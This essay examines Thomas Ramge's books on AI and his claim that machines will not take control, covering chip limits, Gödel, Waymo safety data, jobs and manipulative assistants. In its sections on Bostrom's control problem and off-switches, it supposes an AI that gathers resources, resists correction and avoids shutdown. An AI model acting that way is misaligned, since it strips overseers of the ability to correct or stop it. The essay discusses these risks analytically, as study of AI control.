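# Thomas Ramge on whether to fear AI

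## Ramge's books and what they mean by artificial intelligence

Thomas Ramge, born in Giessen in 1971, is a German non-fiction author who writes about technology and its effects on business and society. His main book on artificial intelligence, *Mensch und Maschine* (2018), is a short introduction for general readers. It appeared in English in 2019 as *Who's Afraid of AI?* He argues that people have little reason to fear machines taking control, and should worry instead about companies that monopolise data and people who use AI to manipulate or oppress others. In the Goethe-Institut's short profile *Thomas Ramge*, he completed the sentence "My worst AI nightmare is…" with "mass manipulation".

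### Career and books

Ramge came to AI as a journalist. He started out as a radio host and television reporter for ARD, the German public broadcasting network, and later covered politics for Deutsche Welle TV, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. phil. Thomas Ramge*. He held a fellowship at the institute, a Berlin research centre, in early 2020. His first books were about West German political scandals and the Flicks, an industrialist dynasty. A library record, KrimDok's *Ramge, Thomas 1971-*, lists him as technology correspondent for the business magazine *brand eins* and for *The Economist*, and dates his doctorate from the Braunschweig University of Art to 2020. His thesis was about how AI systems automate decisions, as he explained in *KI und Roboter*, a podcast that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) recorded in 2023. *Mensch und Maschine* came out two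 years before the doctorate, and it reads like the work of a good reporter. The Weizenbaum profile also lists an industry role, "Chief Explaining Officer" at QuantCo, a German-American analytics company.

His first books on data, *Data Unser* (2012) and *Smart Data* (2015), both written with Björn Bloching and Lars Luck, advised companies on making commercial use of customer data. He turned to economic policy with *Das Digital* (2017), published in English as *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018). He wrote it with the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, and by his own account it stimulated a worldwide debate on data monopolies. *Mensch und Maschine* followed in 2018. In 2020 he published *Augmented Intelligence*, on how software can help people decide, and *Postdigital*, which the summary on Bookmate (2020) presents as an optimistic scenario for a future rich in data.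 In *Access Rules* (2022), he and Mayer-Schönberger again called for large technology firms to open up their data. Ramge thus made the case for sharing data largely with a co-author, but his account of what AI is and whether to fear it is his own.

*Mensch und Maschine* is just under a hundred pages long and appears in a paperback series called "Was bedeutet das alles?" ("What does it all mean?"). The introduction is followed by six chapters: machines that make decisions; the history of AI; how neural networks learn; AI as shop assistant, lawyer and doctor; robots as colleagues; and superintelligence. Superintelligence, meaning an intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, gets about fifteen pages. Ramge says he mainly wants to give an overview of what the technology can do now and in the foreseeable future, and he promises only to touch on the rest.

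Ramge writes for people who hear a great deal about AI but cannot judge it. He observes that start-ups in need of capital call any digital product AI, and that research funders, investors and consumers can hardly tell whether a product learns from data or just follows ordinary program instructions. Matt Sutherland called the English edition "a wonderful primer" in his review for Foreword Reviews (Sutherland, in *Who's Afraid of AI?*). Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019) ran an extract on feedback loops, under a headline about big tech's possible monopoly of AI.

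A new German edition came out in 2024, at 108 pages. The fullest account of it is a review article in Polish by the media scholar Maciej Zweiffel, *Współdziałanie człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji* (2025). The new edition adds ChatGPT to the introduction and to the history chapter, where it is the high point of a run of successes that includes IBM's quiz-winning Watson and the Go program AlphaGo. The edition keeps all the examples and distinctions Ramge used to explain AI in 2018, including a forecast of American economic growth for 2035. He wrote that explanation before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and it now has to cover them too.

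### Decisions on the motorway

For Ramge, AI is the next stage of automation. Heavy equipment took over dirty work long ago, factory robots have grown steadily more dexterous since the 1960s, and office software has helped with routine knowledge work, such as bookkeeping. Now machines make complex decisions that only people could make before. He expects AI systems to decide better, faster and more cheaply than truck drivers, clerks, doctors or investment bankers, provided that the data and the framework for the decision are both sound. He repeats this condition in *The Coming Age of AI*, an interview on the website of his American publisher, The Experiment. By a decision he means the selection of one course of action from many, which a machine can do without any inner life.

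Ramge's worked example is a Tesla on autopilot, doing 130 kilometres an hour in the left lane of a motorway. In the right lane, a column of trucks is doing 90, and the last truck signals left to overtake. The car could hold its speed, accelerate to get past, sound its horn, or brake and let the truck out. Braking is safe only if no impatient driver is two metres behind.

Ramge divides what happens next into recognition, insight and action. In the recognition step, satellite positioning, cameras, laser and radar supply the car's location, the truck's speed, the state of the road and whether there is an emergency lane. Image software classifies the flashing light as the truck's indicator rather than a lamp at some roadworks. In the insight step, an on-board computer compares the live data with stored data and programmed rules within fractions of a second. Under the traffic rules, the truck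 may pull out only if nothing is coming from behind, so the Tesla has right of way. But the system also uses feedback data, meaning data on the results of its past outputs, gathered over what Ramge puts at many billions of miles of driving. These data show that truck drivers do not always obey the rule. The computer therefore takes into account the probability that this truck will pull out anyway, and selects the manoeuvre that best avoids a crash while still making good time. In the action step, a driver-assistance system would beep and leave the choice to the human, while an autopilot brakes, honks or drives on.

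If the Tesla crashes, it sends that result to a central computer, and after the next software update, Ramge writes, all other Teslas will "hopefully" drive more defensively in similar situations. In his more everyday examples, a lending program that has approved too many bad loans tightens its criteria, and a harvesting machine that has picked unripe apples adjusts the mix of red and green at which it picks them. Ramge sees this built-in self-correction as the essential difference between AI and older software.

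The example only partly supports that conclusion. Some of the car's behaviour comes from traffic laws that programmers coded by hand, as in older software. The car also relies on the manufacturer's computer and updates to correct its behaviour, so the company accumulates data from every car it has sold. This advantage matters a good deal in Ramge's argument about data monopolies.

In the preface to *Augmented Intelligence*, Ramge uses the word "decision" more strictly: when everything is clear, people do not decide at all but only carry out a logical conclusion. The Tesla does decide in one sense, because the truck driver's next move is uncertain. But engineers have already turned that uncertainty into a probability and set how much a risk of collision weighs against a few seconds saved, so the car only has to calculate. By the stricter usage, the engineers did much of the deciding beforehand.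 The 2018 definition still holds if it is read modestly, as a claim that AI automates the choice of means towards goals that people have set.

### Polanyi's paradox

Programmers failed for decades to make computers drive, and Ramge explains why with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's paradox, which says that people know more than they can state as rules. Anyone can recognise a neighbour, or George Clooney, in bad light with half the face covered, but nobody can say exactly how. A parent can't write down exactly how to teach a child to ski, either. Ramge also cites Potter Stewart, the American Supreme Court justice who struggled to define pornography and said instead that he knew it when he saw it. Since the 1940s, programming a computer had meant giving it a theoretical model made of explicit rules, so programmers could not give it knowledge that they were unable to spell out.

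Learning from examples avoids the obstacle because nobody has to write the rule. People set a goal, then supply examples and feedback on whether the machine has reached it. Zweiffel relays the book's example of a computer learning to recognise horses. The computer first receives many pictures labelled as horses and builds a pattern of features from them. Each correct recognition then strengthens particular nodes in its network, which makes the next picture easier to recognise. The people who prepare the pictures need to be able to recognise a horse, but they don't have to define one.

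Ramge overstates the case when he writes that AI dissolves the paradox. After training, the know-how is stored in a network's numerical settings, and people still cannot read it as rules. Zweiffel's summary of the 2024 edition includes a practical problem this causes: in simulated lending decisions, neural networks followed paths that resembled human stereotype and prejudice. This is why there are calls for "explainable AI", systems that show how they reached a result as well as the result.

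### Weak and strong AI

Ramge reports the dispute over whether any of this deserves to be called intelligence, but mostly avoids it. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, preferred to read the German abbreviation KI as *künftige Informatik*, "future computer science", and many researchers consistently say "machine learning" instead. Ramge uses a pragmatic distinction between weak and strong AI, which he credits to the American philosopher John Searle. Weak AI is a computer system doing a task that people until recently thought only a human could do, and only by thinking, such as processing insurance cases or writing sports reports. The machine need not do the task the way a person would. Strong AI, in Ramge's usage, is a machine with general intelligence and possibly a self-image, consciousness and interests of its own, which he calls science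 fiction for the time being.

Searle distinguished weak from strong AI differently. For him, weak AI was the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and strong AI was the view that a suitably programmed computer actually has one. He attacked strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to match incoming symbols to outgoing ones, producing answers that look fluent to Chinese speakers outside. Searle held that nobody in the room understands a word of Chinese. His distinction does not depend on ability, so on his view a computer could outdo every human expert and still have no mind.

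Ramge's version ties mind and ability together, so a reader who doubts that machines will ever be conscious may conclude that they will never be generally capable either. Nothing in Searle supports that inference. The pairing also leaves no clear place for systems like ChatGPT. In The Experiment's interview, Ramge called AI systems "idiot savants", useful experts within narrow specialties. That was a fair description of AlphaGo, which cannot recognise a horse, but it fits ChatGPT badly, because a program that can converse about both tax law and cookery is not narrow in the same way, even if it lacks consciousness. Yet the 2024 edition, as Zweiffel describes it, covers ChatGPT and keeps the same two categories.

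This definition also sets no upper limit on weak AI, because each new task a machine takes over counts as more weak AI. Ramge points out that people find a machine intelligent only while its skill is new. Pocket calculators, chess computers and navigation apps each impressed people for a while and then seemed banal. Weak AI could in principle grow to cover most of the mental work people do, and Ramge could still call strong AI science fiction.

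### Kitty Hawk, Kurzweil and Bostrom

Ramge illustrates the pace of change in AI with Kitty Hawk, the place in North Carolina where the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. He writes that AI researchers, like the early aviators, spent decades making boastful announcements and then crashing, before the technology took off. His main example is the driverless car. In 2004 the American defence department offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself over 241 kilometres of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got stuck within the first 15. Eight years later Google reported that its robot cars had covered hundreds of thousands of kilometres in traffic without an accident. Aviation had become an industry twenty years after the first flight, and AI could develop in the same way.

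The comparison is a good warning against dismissing a technology because it has often failed, but it is less useful as a forecast. In 2018 Ramge said that driverless driving was solved in principle and that the path to a mass-market vehicle was clear. In the bpb podcast in 2023, he said that nobody can predict real breakthroughs, that people identify radical innovations only in hindsight, and that AI, despite its current surge, was not fundamentally new. If he is right about hindsight, nobody could have identified a Kitty Hawk moment in 2018.

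Ramge places himself between Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom on where artificial intelligence will lead, and told The Experiment that he looks for his own answers "among the extreme scenarios". Kurzweil, an inventor, author and Google researcher, represents the euphoric camp in Silicon Valley, which sees learning machines as the key to all the great problems of the age. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, represents the "apocalyptics", who fear that machines will seize power and humanity will end. Ramge remarks that extreme positions make headlines and are good business for the people who hold them, though he grants that they draw many readers to the subject.

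This does not answer Kurzweil or Bostrom, because whether a view sells has no bearing on whether it is true. Moderate views also sell. Ramge says his own books have sold more than two million copies. It is also misleading to describe his position as a middle one. Kurzweil and Bostrom both take seriously the prospect of machines that far surpass people, and they disagree about what would follow. Ramge doubts that such machines will exist, at least for the foreseeable future, so he needs to argue for that doubt.

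"Apocalyptic" is a poor description of Bostrom's reasoning. In his best-known illustration, which the magazine Skeptic retells, a machine that makes paperclips runs out of raw material and starts using whatever other atoms it can get. The machine needs great ability and a goal that people specified carelessly, but it doesn't need malice or consciousness. This may seem far-fetched, but it is a conditional argument about what could happen if such a machine existed. To answer it, a critic has to show that the machine is impossible or very remote, or that people would keep control of it. Calling strong AI science fiction doesn't answer it if "strong" means having a mind, because the machine doesn't need one.

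Ramge discusses the question of remoteness in his last chapter, and in the 2019 interview he bases his argument on the fact that computer scientists know of no technological path to a superhuman machine dictator. The epigraph he chose for *Mensch und Maschine* is awkward for that argument. In it, Wilbur Wright recalls telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would still not be flying in fifty years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

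## Whether machines could take control

Ramge wrote in 2018 that AI systems will not subjugate people *vorerst*, "for the time being", and he kept that qualification in the English edition a year later. He told The Experiment in 2019 that nobody knows what computers will be able to do in two hundred years. He takes the subject more seriously than his jokes suggest. In the first chapter of the German book he writes that a superintelligence beyond human control could be a more pressing question for humanity than job losses. He wants people to weigh the long-term effects of AI while they develop it, as people failed to do with the combustion engine.

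In his 2019 interview, Ramge argues that computer scientists know of no technical path to a superhuman dictator and that human stupidity is a more likely cause of catastrophe. According to Zweiffel's review of the 2024 edition, he also argues in the book's last chapter that chips will run into physical limits, that computers solve known problems without finding new ones, and that a system which examines itself runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The review gives each of these three points only a sentence or two, so Ramge's own wording may be more careful.

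The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 does not seem to have changed Ramge's mind. In the 2023 bpb podcast he said he did not believe in the dystopia and that people rather than machines would solve the great problems of the time. But the conversation was mostly about work and did not cover superintelligence. The 2024 edition keeps the older technical argument.

### The missing path

In 2018 many sober observers would have agreed that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Christoph Kehl (2018), summarising a study for the German parliament's technology assessment office, reported that robots still struggled to recognise and grip ordinary household objects. He concluded that a machine takeover was science fiction and that people could only speculate about whether or when AI would match human intelligence.

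The lack of a known path to superintelligence is weak evidence about the long run, though, because people often learn how to build something only shortly before they build it. AI companies now have a possible path, which is to use AI to do AI research so that each generation of systems helps build the next. This approach may stop well short of superintelligence, but sceptics now have to explain why it would.

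Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is close to Ramge's position. It rejects the industry's expectation of general intelligence by 2030 or sooner, and argues that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity. But it also argues that labs that want to build superintelligence must eventually face the risk.

### Chips and brains

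The processing power of chips has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. In Zweiffel's summary, Ramge objects that the doubling has to end, because signals stop being clean once a circuit's paths are too thin. He links this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The physics is broadly right. When a barrier inside a chip is only a few atoms thick, electrons leak through it, and the chip's "on" and "off" states are no longer reliably distinct.

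But this limits the size of a single component. Engineers can still connect thousands of chips, design them for the arithmetic that neural networks need, or find training methods that use less computation. Ramge himself names graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, among the key tools of deep learning. The argument works only if the limit lies below what a superintelligence requires, and nobody knows what that is. The human brain runs on roughly twenty watts, so physics allows human intelligence to run on little power.

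In his review of the English edition, Sutherland writes that the best minds in the field cannot imagine even the first steps towards a machine as complex as the brain, which has 86 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand connections. This matters only if a machine has to copy the brain to match it. According to Zweiffel, Ramge explains in his chapter on neural networks that developers no longer try to reproduce the brain and instead imitate its work with mathematics and statistics.

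The same reply applies to a more ambitious argument by Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and that no one can create a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. Even if they are right about the brain, a machine could still surpass people by other means, as chess programs have done.

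### What Gödel proved

Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 concern formal systems, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check step by step. They apply to any such system that can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem is that the system's language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency. Ramge presumably has this second theorem in mind when he asks whether a digital system can examine itself as a critical human being can.

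Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also verify that a proof of G exists. That would contradict G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true.

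The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this that people surpass any machine, since people can see that G is true. But people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, they can establish only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that as well. Nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, or that the theorem does not apply to it.

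Gödel's theorem limits formal proof, but it doesn't exempt people from a limit that binds machines. A machine doesn't need to prove its own consistency to design a drug or break into a computer network, and the theorem didn't prevent IBM's Deep Blue from beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Incomplete self-examination can still be useful. Programs already find faults in other programs, and a system can test a change to itself by experiment.

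Against Professional Philosophy's *Artificial but Not Intelligent* (2023) applies a similar idea to learning. It treats a learning algorithm as a procedure that turns training data into programs and thus lists computable functions. No such list can be complete, because one can always define a function that differs from the first function on the list at the input 1, from the second at the input 2, and so on. Every learning algorithm therefore has tasks that it cannot master. But these tasks vary with the algorithm, and the proof gives no reason to think that people could master the ones a given machine cannot.

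If Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters for superintelligence at all, it is a problem for safety. A machine that rewrites itself cannot prove, from its own axioms alone, that those axioms will never lead to a contradiction. The theorem therefore rules out one possible guarantee about what the machine will become, but it does not stop the machine from improving.

### Known problems and new ones

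Ramge's most interesting premise is that computers solve known problems and do not identify new ones. He argues that they find patterns in enormous streams of data but fail where there are no data. He had already given something of a counterexample in *Mensch fragt, Maschine antwortet*, an extract from the book that a political journal published in 2018. There he wrote that algorithms had found features, unknown in the medical literature, that distinguish benign from malignant tumours. He concluded that neural networks do top-level research.

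The two passages are compatible if choosing a problem is different from solving it. Doctors already wanted to tell the tumours apart, and the software found a new way to do it. The mathematics of late 2026 fits the same description on a much larger scale. People had also chosen the Riemann hypothesis, which had been famous since 1859 when it was proved with AI in November 2026.

That keeps Ramge's premise literally true but leaves it with very little force. No data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a machine that needs to have seen the answer could not have helped to find one. A long proof also requires someone, or something, to come up with intermediate questions that nobody has asked before.

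Ramge's book also weakens the claim that machines can do nothing without data. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, as Zweiffel relays, so it produced its own training data. Ramge concludes from the victories of AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus that intuition and creativity are not exclusively human. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most research lacks, so AlphaGo's example doesn't show that a machine could decide which field deserves attention.

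A machine given a goal by someone else still has many problems to solve to reach it, so it's hard to see why anyone should feel reassured about control even if machines never chose their own research topics.

### Bostrom's control problem

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the question of how people could control a superintelligence. He opens his book (*Superintelligenz* in German) with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper. Most of them fly off to look for an egg. A few stay behind with a sceptic named Scronkfinkle to work out how to tame an owl, which is difficult without one to practise on. They fear that the others will return with an egg before they have finished.

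Bostrom reasons that intelligence gives power. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, though most people bear them no ill will. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate could likewise depend on machines. People have the advantage of building the machines, and could in principle build one that protects human values. Bostrom thinks this looks very hard, and that people may get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction.

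Like the paperclip machine, a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without any malice. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. He also holds that very different goals call for similar means. A machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases would both do better if they had more resources and nobody switched them off.

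According to Zweiffel, Ramge attributes the dangers of AI to human laziness or recklessness, since AI has no intentions of its own. Bostrom could accept almost all of that, because in his examples people also make the first mistake, when they specify the goal. Unlike Ramge, he thinks they might not be able to undo it.

Bostrom's argument is open to reasonable doubt. It assumes a machine that pursues a goal consistently over a long time, and current systems often lose track of a task. It also assumes that machines will go fairly suddenly from being manageable to being beyond human control. If their ability grows in smaller steps, developers can learn from their failures. Unlike the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, who had no owl to practise on, AI companies already have several early systems they can practise controlling.

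### Off-switches

When Ramge separates malicious people from machines that one need not fear, he leaves out accidents of this kind, in which nobody involved wants the harm. He does allow for them elsewhere, telling The Experiment that the question of machine control would become increasingly important, and that people might at some point need to build switch-off mechanisms, as they do for nuclear power plants. The idea dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a line Wilks (2019) quotes in a lecture on the dangers of AI.

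Ramge's comparison with nuclear power perhaps illustrates a different point from the one he intended. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but melted down afterwards because the cooling failed. A working switch was only one part of safety. Unlike a reactor, a machine that pursues a goal would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off.

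Suppose, though, that the machine is unsure whether its plan is good for people. It estimates a 60% chance that the plan has a value of 10 to them and a 40% chance that it has a value of -10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it waits for a person who will reliably stop a bad plan, the expected value is 6, so a machine that aims at the best result for people should not disable its off-switch. The advantage of waiting disappears if the machine is certain that it is right, or if the person often stops good plans by mistake. Whether an off-switch works therefore depends partly on what the machine has learned to aim at, and someone also has to notice in time that the switch needs using.

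### Human folly

Ramge told The Experiment that human stupidity is much more likely than AI to wipe people off the planet, citing nuclear war, dangerous viruses and reluctance to address climate change. He may well be right about the ranking, but he gives no probabilities, and the risk from AI could be smaller than the risk of nuclear war and still be far too large. The two causes also overlap, since rushing to release a powerful AI system would itself be an example of human stupidity.

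Doubt about superintelligence can also be a reason for more caution in building it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues against accepting more climate damage now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair it later. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to think superintelligence is close enough to justify taking substantial risks to build it. Ramge's scepticism supports that conclusion against Kurzweil's optimism at least as well as it supports staying calm about Bostrom's warnings.

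Ramge also complains that talk of human extinction distracts from the dangers of weak AI, among which he ranks data monopolies, manipulation and state surveillance. More recently, O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* has criticised technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Such stories can serve the companies that tell them, but Ramge offers no evidence that worrying about one danger makes people neglect the others. At a German press briefing in December 2023, Science Media Center's *AGI und Alignment*, the hosts recalled the same complaint from earlier debates. They said that the market power of a few firms and their lack of accountability had partly got worse, but that one could now discuss superintelligence without hiding such problems.

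Ramge makes part of a better case for restraint, one that doesn't depend on the chips or Gödel, when he describes how slowly new technology spreads. In the 2018 extract he notes that strict regulation makes the way from the laboratory to the hospital long and difficult. In the 2023 bpb podcast he said that there were few robots in everyday life and that automation was not advancing fast enough. Neither remark was about superintelligence, but both bear on control. If institutions take years to hand over important decisions to machines, people have time to notice what goes wrong, however capable the machines are. But slow adoption would not protect people from a machine that did harm while its developers were still testing it.

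## What AI can do for people, and what people can do with it

Ramge also thinks that people die when AI is adopted slowly. In *Who's Afraid of AI?* he writes that if driverless cars can halve traffic deaths within ten years, "we have to do it", and that doctors who worry about their fees must not hold up software that recognises cancer cells. He told The Experiment that using intelligent machines will be "an ethical imperative" in many contexts.

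### The duty to use a safer machine

Ramge argues that human drivers kill a great many people, that machines would kill fewer, and that people ought to prevent deaths when they can. He also assumes, without saying so, that the safety comparison is fair, so that easier roads or healthier patients don't explain the machine's better record. His other unstated premise is that someone answers for the machine's errors, as a careless driver or doctor has to.

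His duty also seems to conflict with his view of crash dilemmas. If a car must hit either a mother with a baby or five pensioners, he says that in civilian life nobody may, in theory, sacrifice some people to save more. Yet a switch to driverless cars would presumably kill a few people who would have lived under human driving. The two views are compatible if the switch lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will crash, but not if the cars protect their passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

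### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, so the passengers' safety does not come at the expense of people outside the car.

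Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for the areas it serves, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raised that rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and those were also 82% rarer.

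The comparison leaves out freeways and snow, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person gains less from letting the car drive. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to show a reliable difference in deaths alone, which are the subject of Ramge's argument.

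An outside study reached a similar conclusion. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

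Ramge's worked example was a Tesla on autopilot. He wrote in 2018 that machines were already demonstrably better drivers than people on clearly marked motorways in good weather. Waymo's figures cannot confirm this, since they exclude motorways and involve no human supervisor. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

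Still, these are good figures, and they make a real case for a duty to allow cars like Waymo's on streets like the ones they already use. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which deploying a slightly safer system early prevents more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

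The premise about responsibility is weaker. A public duty to use driverless cars makes little sense unless regulators can find out when they fail. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders cannot work out how often its rivals' cars crash per mile. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits, in part because officials said it had misrepresented safety information.

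### What became of Watson

Ramge's main medical example in 2018 was IBM's Watson. He wrote that at the New York Genome Center it could analyse a patient's genome and suggest a therapy in ten minutes, while highly qualified doctors needed 160 hours. He measured the benefit in lives saved. According to Zweiffel, the example is still in the 2024 edition.

The Watson example has aged badly. The figures came from a comparison on one patient with a brain tumour, which measured how long the analysis took and could not show that it helped anyone live longer. MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, had already shelved its own Watson project after spending about 62 million dollars, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. The new edition in 2024 was a chance to acknowledge these problems.

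Breast cancer screening provides better evidence for Ramge's point. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, but the trial was randomised, and a doctor was still responsible for each decision. Ramge described a similar experience to The Experiment, in which software judged a dark mole on his arm harmless and his dermatologist agreed.

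### Engels' pause

In his other Watson example, the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual used the system to check customers' claims and planned to do without 34 employees as a result.

In 2018 Ramge said that nobody could tell whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create more, as earlier technologies had. He recalled the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, who smashed mechanical looms while output rose and their working conditions got worse. The historian Robert Allen calls the stagnation of British wages from about 1790 to 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the workers' misery. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. On these figures, labour's share of income (the wage divided by output per worker) fell by nearly a quarter. The gains later reached workers' children and grandchildren.

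Ramge concluded that AI is more dangerous the faster it spreads, because people have less time to retrain and governments have less time to adapt social insurance, which makes another lost generation more likely. He thought every forecast, hopeful or gloomy, contained too many doubtful variables. These forecasts included the consultancy Accenture's projection that AI could nearly double American growth, to 4.6% a year by 2035, and the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that about half of American jobs were at risk.

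A year later he told The Experiment that office workers would see machines take over jobs that had seemed safe, as factory workers already had. According to Zweiffel, the 2024 edition says an hour of skilled work in Germany costs 60 to 70 euros and an hour of robot work costs 3 to 6. That difference gives employers a clear reason to automate.

### More confident in 2023

By the 2023 bpb podcast, Ramge no longer worried that work might run out. He said that twenty years of digitalisation had not reduced the number of jobs, and that Germany and the United States were both short of workers. Mass unemployment would require machines to automate most of life and human creativity to decline at the same time, and he doubted that creativity would decline. He expected people with spare time to invent new things that only people could make, and care for the old and sick to matter more. At the end he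 again cited Frey and Osborne's study, which he said had predicted that half of American work could be automated, and he said it was good that this had not happened.

Frey and Osborne (2013) made a more limited claim in *The Future of Employment*. They had machine-learning researchers judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job required, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a better than 70% chance of being automatable, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear.

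The estimate covered two decades, to 2033, so 2023 was too early to declare it wrong. Full employment couldn't refute it anyway, because it concerned what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) had a better objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They looked at the tasks individual workers perform, which differ a lot within one occupation, and found only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Ramge had noted in 2018 that colleagues doubted the method behind the estimate, which was a sounder criticism than pointing to full employment.

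Evidence since then is mixed, and some of it is worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to track employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. Labour's share of American income is also lower than it was around 2000.

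A falling labor share of income is one symptom of an Engels' pause, but wages can still rise while the share falls if output grows faster. The American decline also began long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Neither finding points to mass unemployment, but they do suggest that Ramge asked the better question in 2018, when he worried about who would lose out during the transition.

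His argument from creativity also has a gap, because new kinds of work help people only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Unlike a loom, which could not learn the jobs that replaced weaving, a system that learns from examples may well learn new jobs soon after people invent them. Ramge answers in the podcast that machines can only simulate empathy, and in Sleek's *Artificial Intelligence as a Creativity Engine* he describes AI as an amplifier of human creativity. He may be right on both counts, but an employer could still decide that simulated empathy is good enough for a helpline, or that it needs fewer designers once AI has tripled each one's output.

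In the same podcast he said he was wary of forecasts because nobody has data about the future. Yet he has no worries about whether there will be enough work, which is hard to reconcile with this.

### Salespeople in disguise

Ramge worries more about what people will do to one another with AI. He expects people to delegate many daily decisions to software assistants, and asks whose interests those assistants will serve. A dating service might favour a man who has paid for a premium account. A driverless taxi might take its passenger past an electronics shop just as an advertisement lights up for the glasses he wants. A health app could raise a false alarm to sell a medicine. Ramge writes that most assistants today are "salespeople in disguise". He accepts this as long as the selling is open and nobody secretly takes advantage of the customer.

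Ramge uses the term "nanny tech" for technology that pampers people by taking over their everyday choices. He says people often won't care who is advising them, and many will pay extra for the convenience. He holds people mainly responsible for how far they let this go. But he thinks the state and the market should make sure people can choose among neutral assistants that carry a seal of approval, and that the state should shut down fraudulent ones.

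Ramge's model for neutrality is the independent price-comparison site, but this is not entirely reassuring because many such sites depend on commissions from the sellers they list. A neutrality seal would also be difficult to award when each customer gets different advice. An inspector could send the same request many times, changing only how much a seller pays the assistant's operator, and see whether the recommendation changes. The test requires access to the operator's system, which an operator with something to hide will not provide voluntarily.

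### China's social credit system

Ramge calls governments perhaps the greatest danger on his list. He describes a state that identifies jaywalkers by their faces, pursues them with drones, scans chats for subversive ideas, and calculates each citizen's trustworthiness from phone, payment and criminal records. Such a state could use data to steer people's behaviour without putting soldiers on the street. He wrote in 2019 that all the technology for this already existed.

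Zweiffel reports that the 2024 edition treats nanny tech as the soft form of control and China's points system as the hard form. Most Chinese reportedly accept the system because it brings considerable benefits as well as penalties. *Social Scoring China* describes a similar picture from Western headlines, in which an algorithm continually updates every citizen's score in a central state account.

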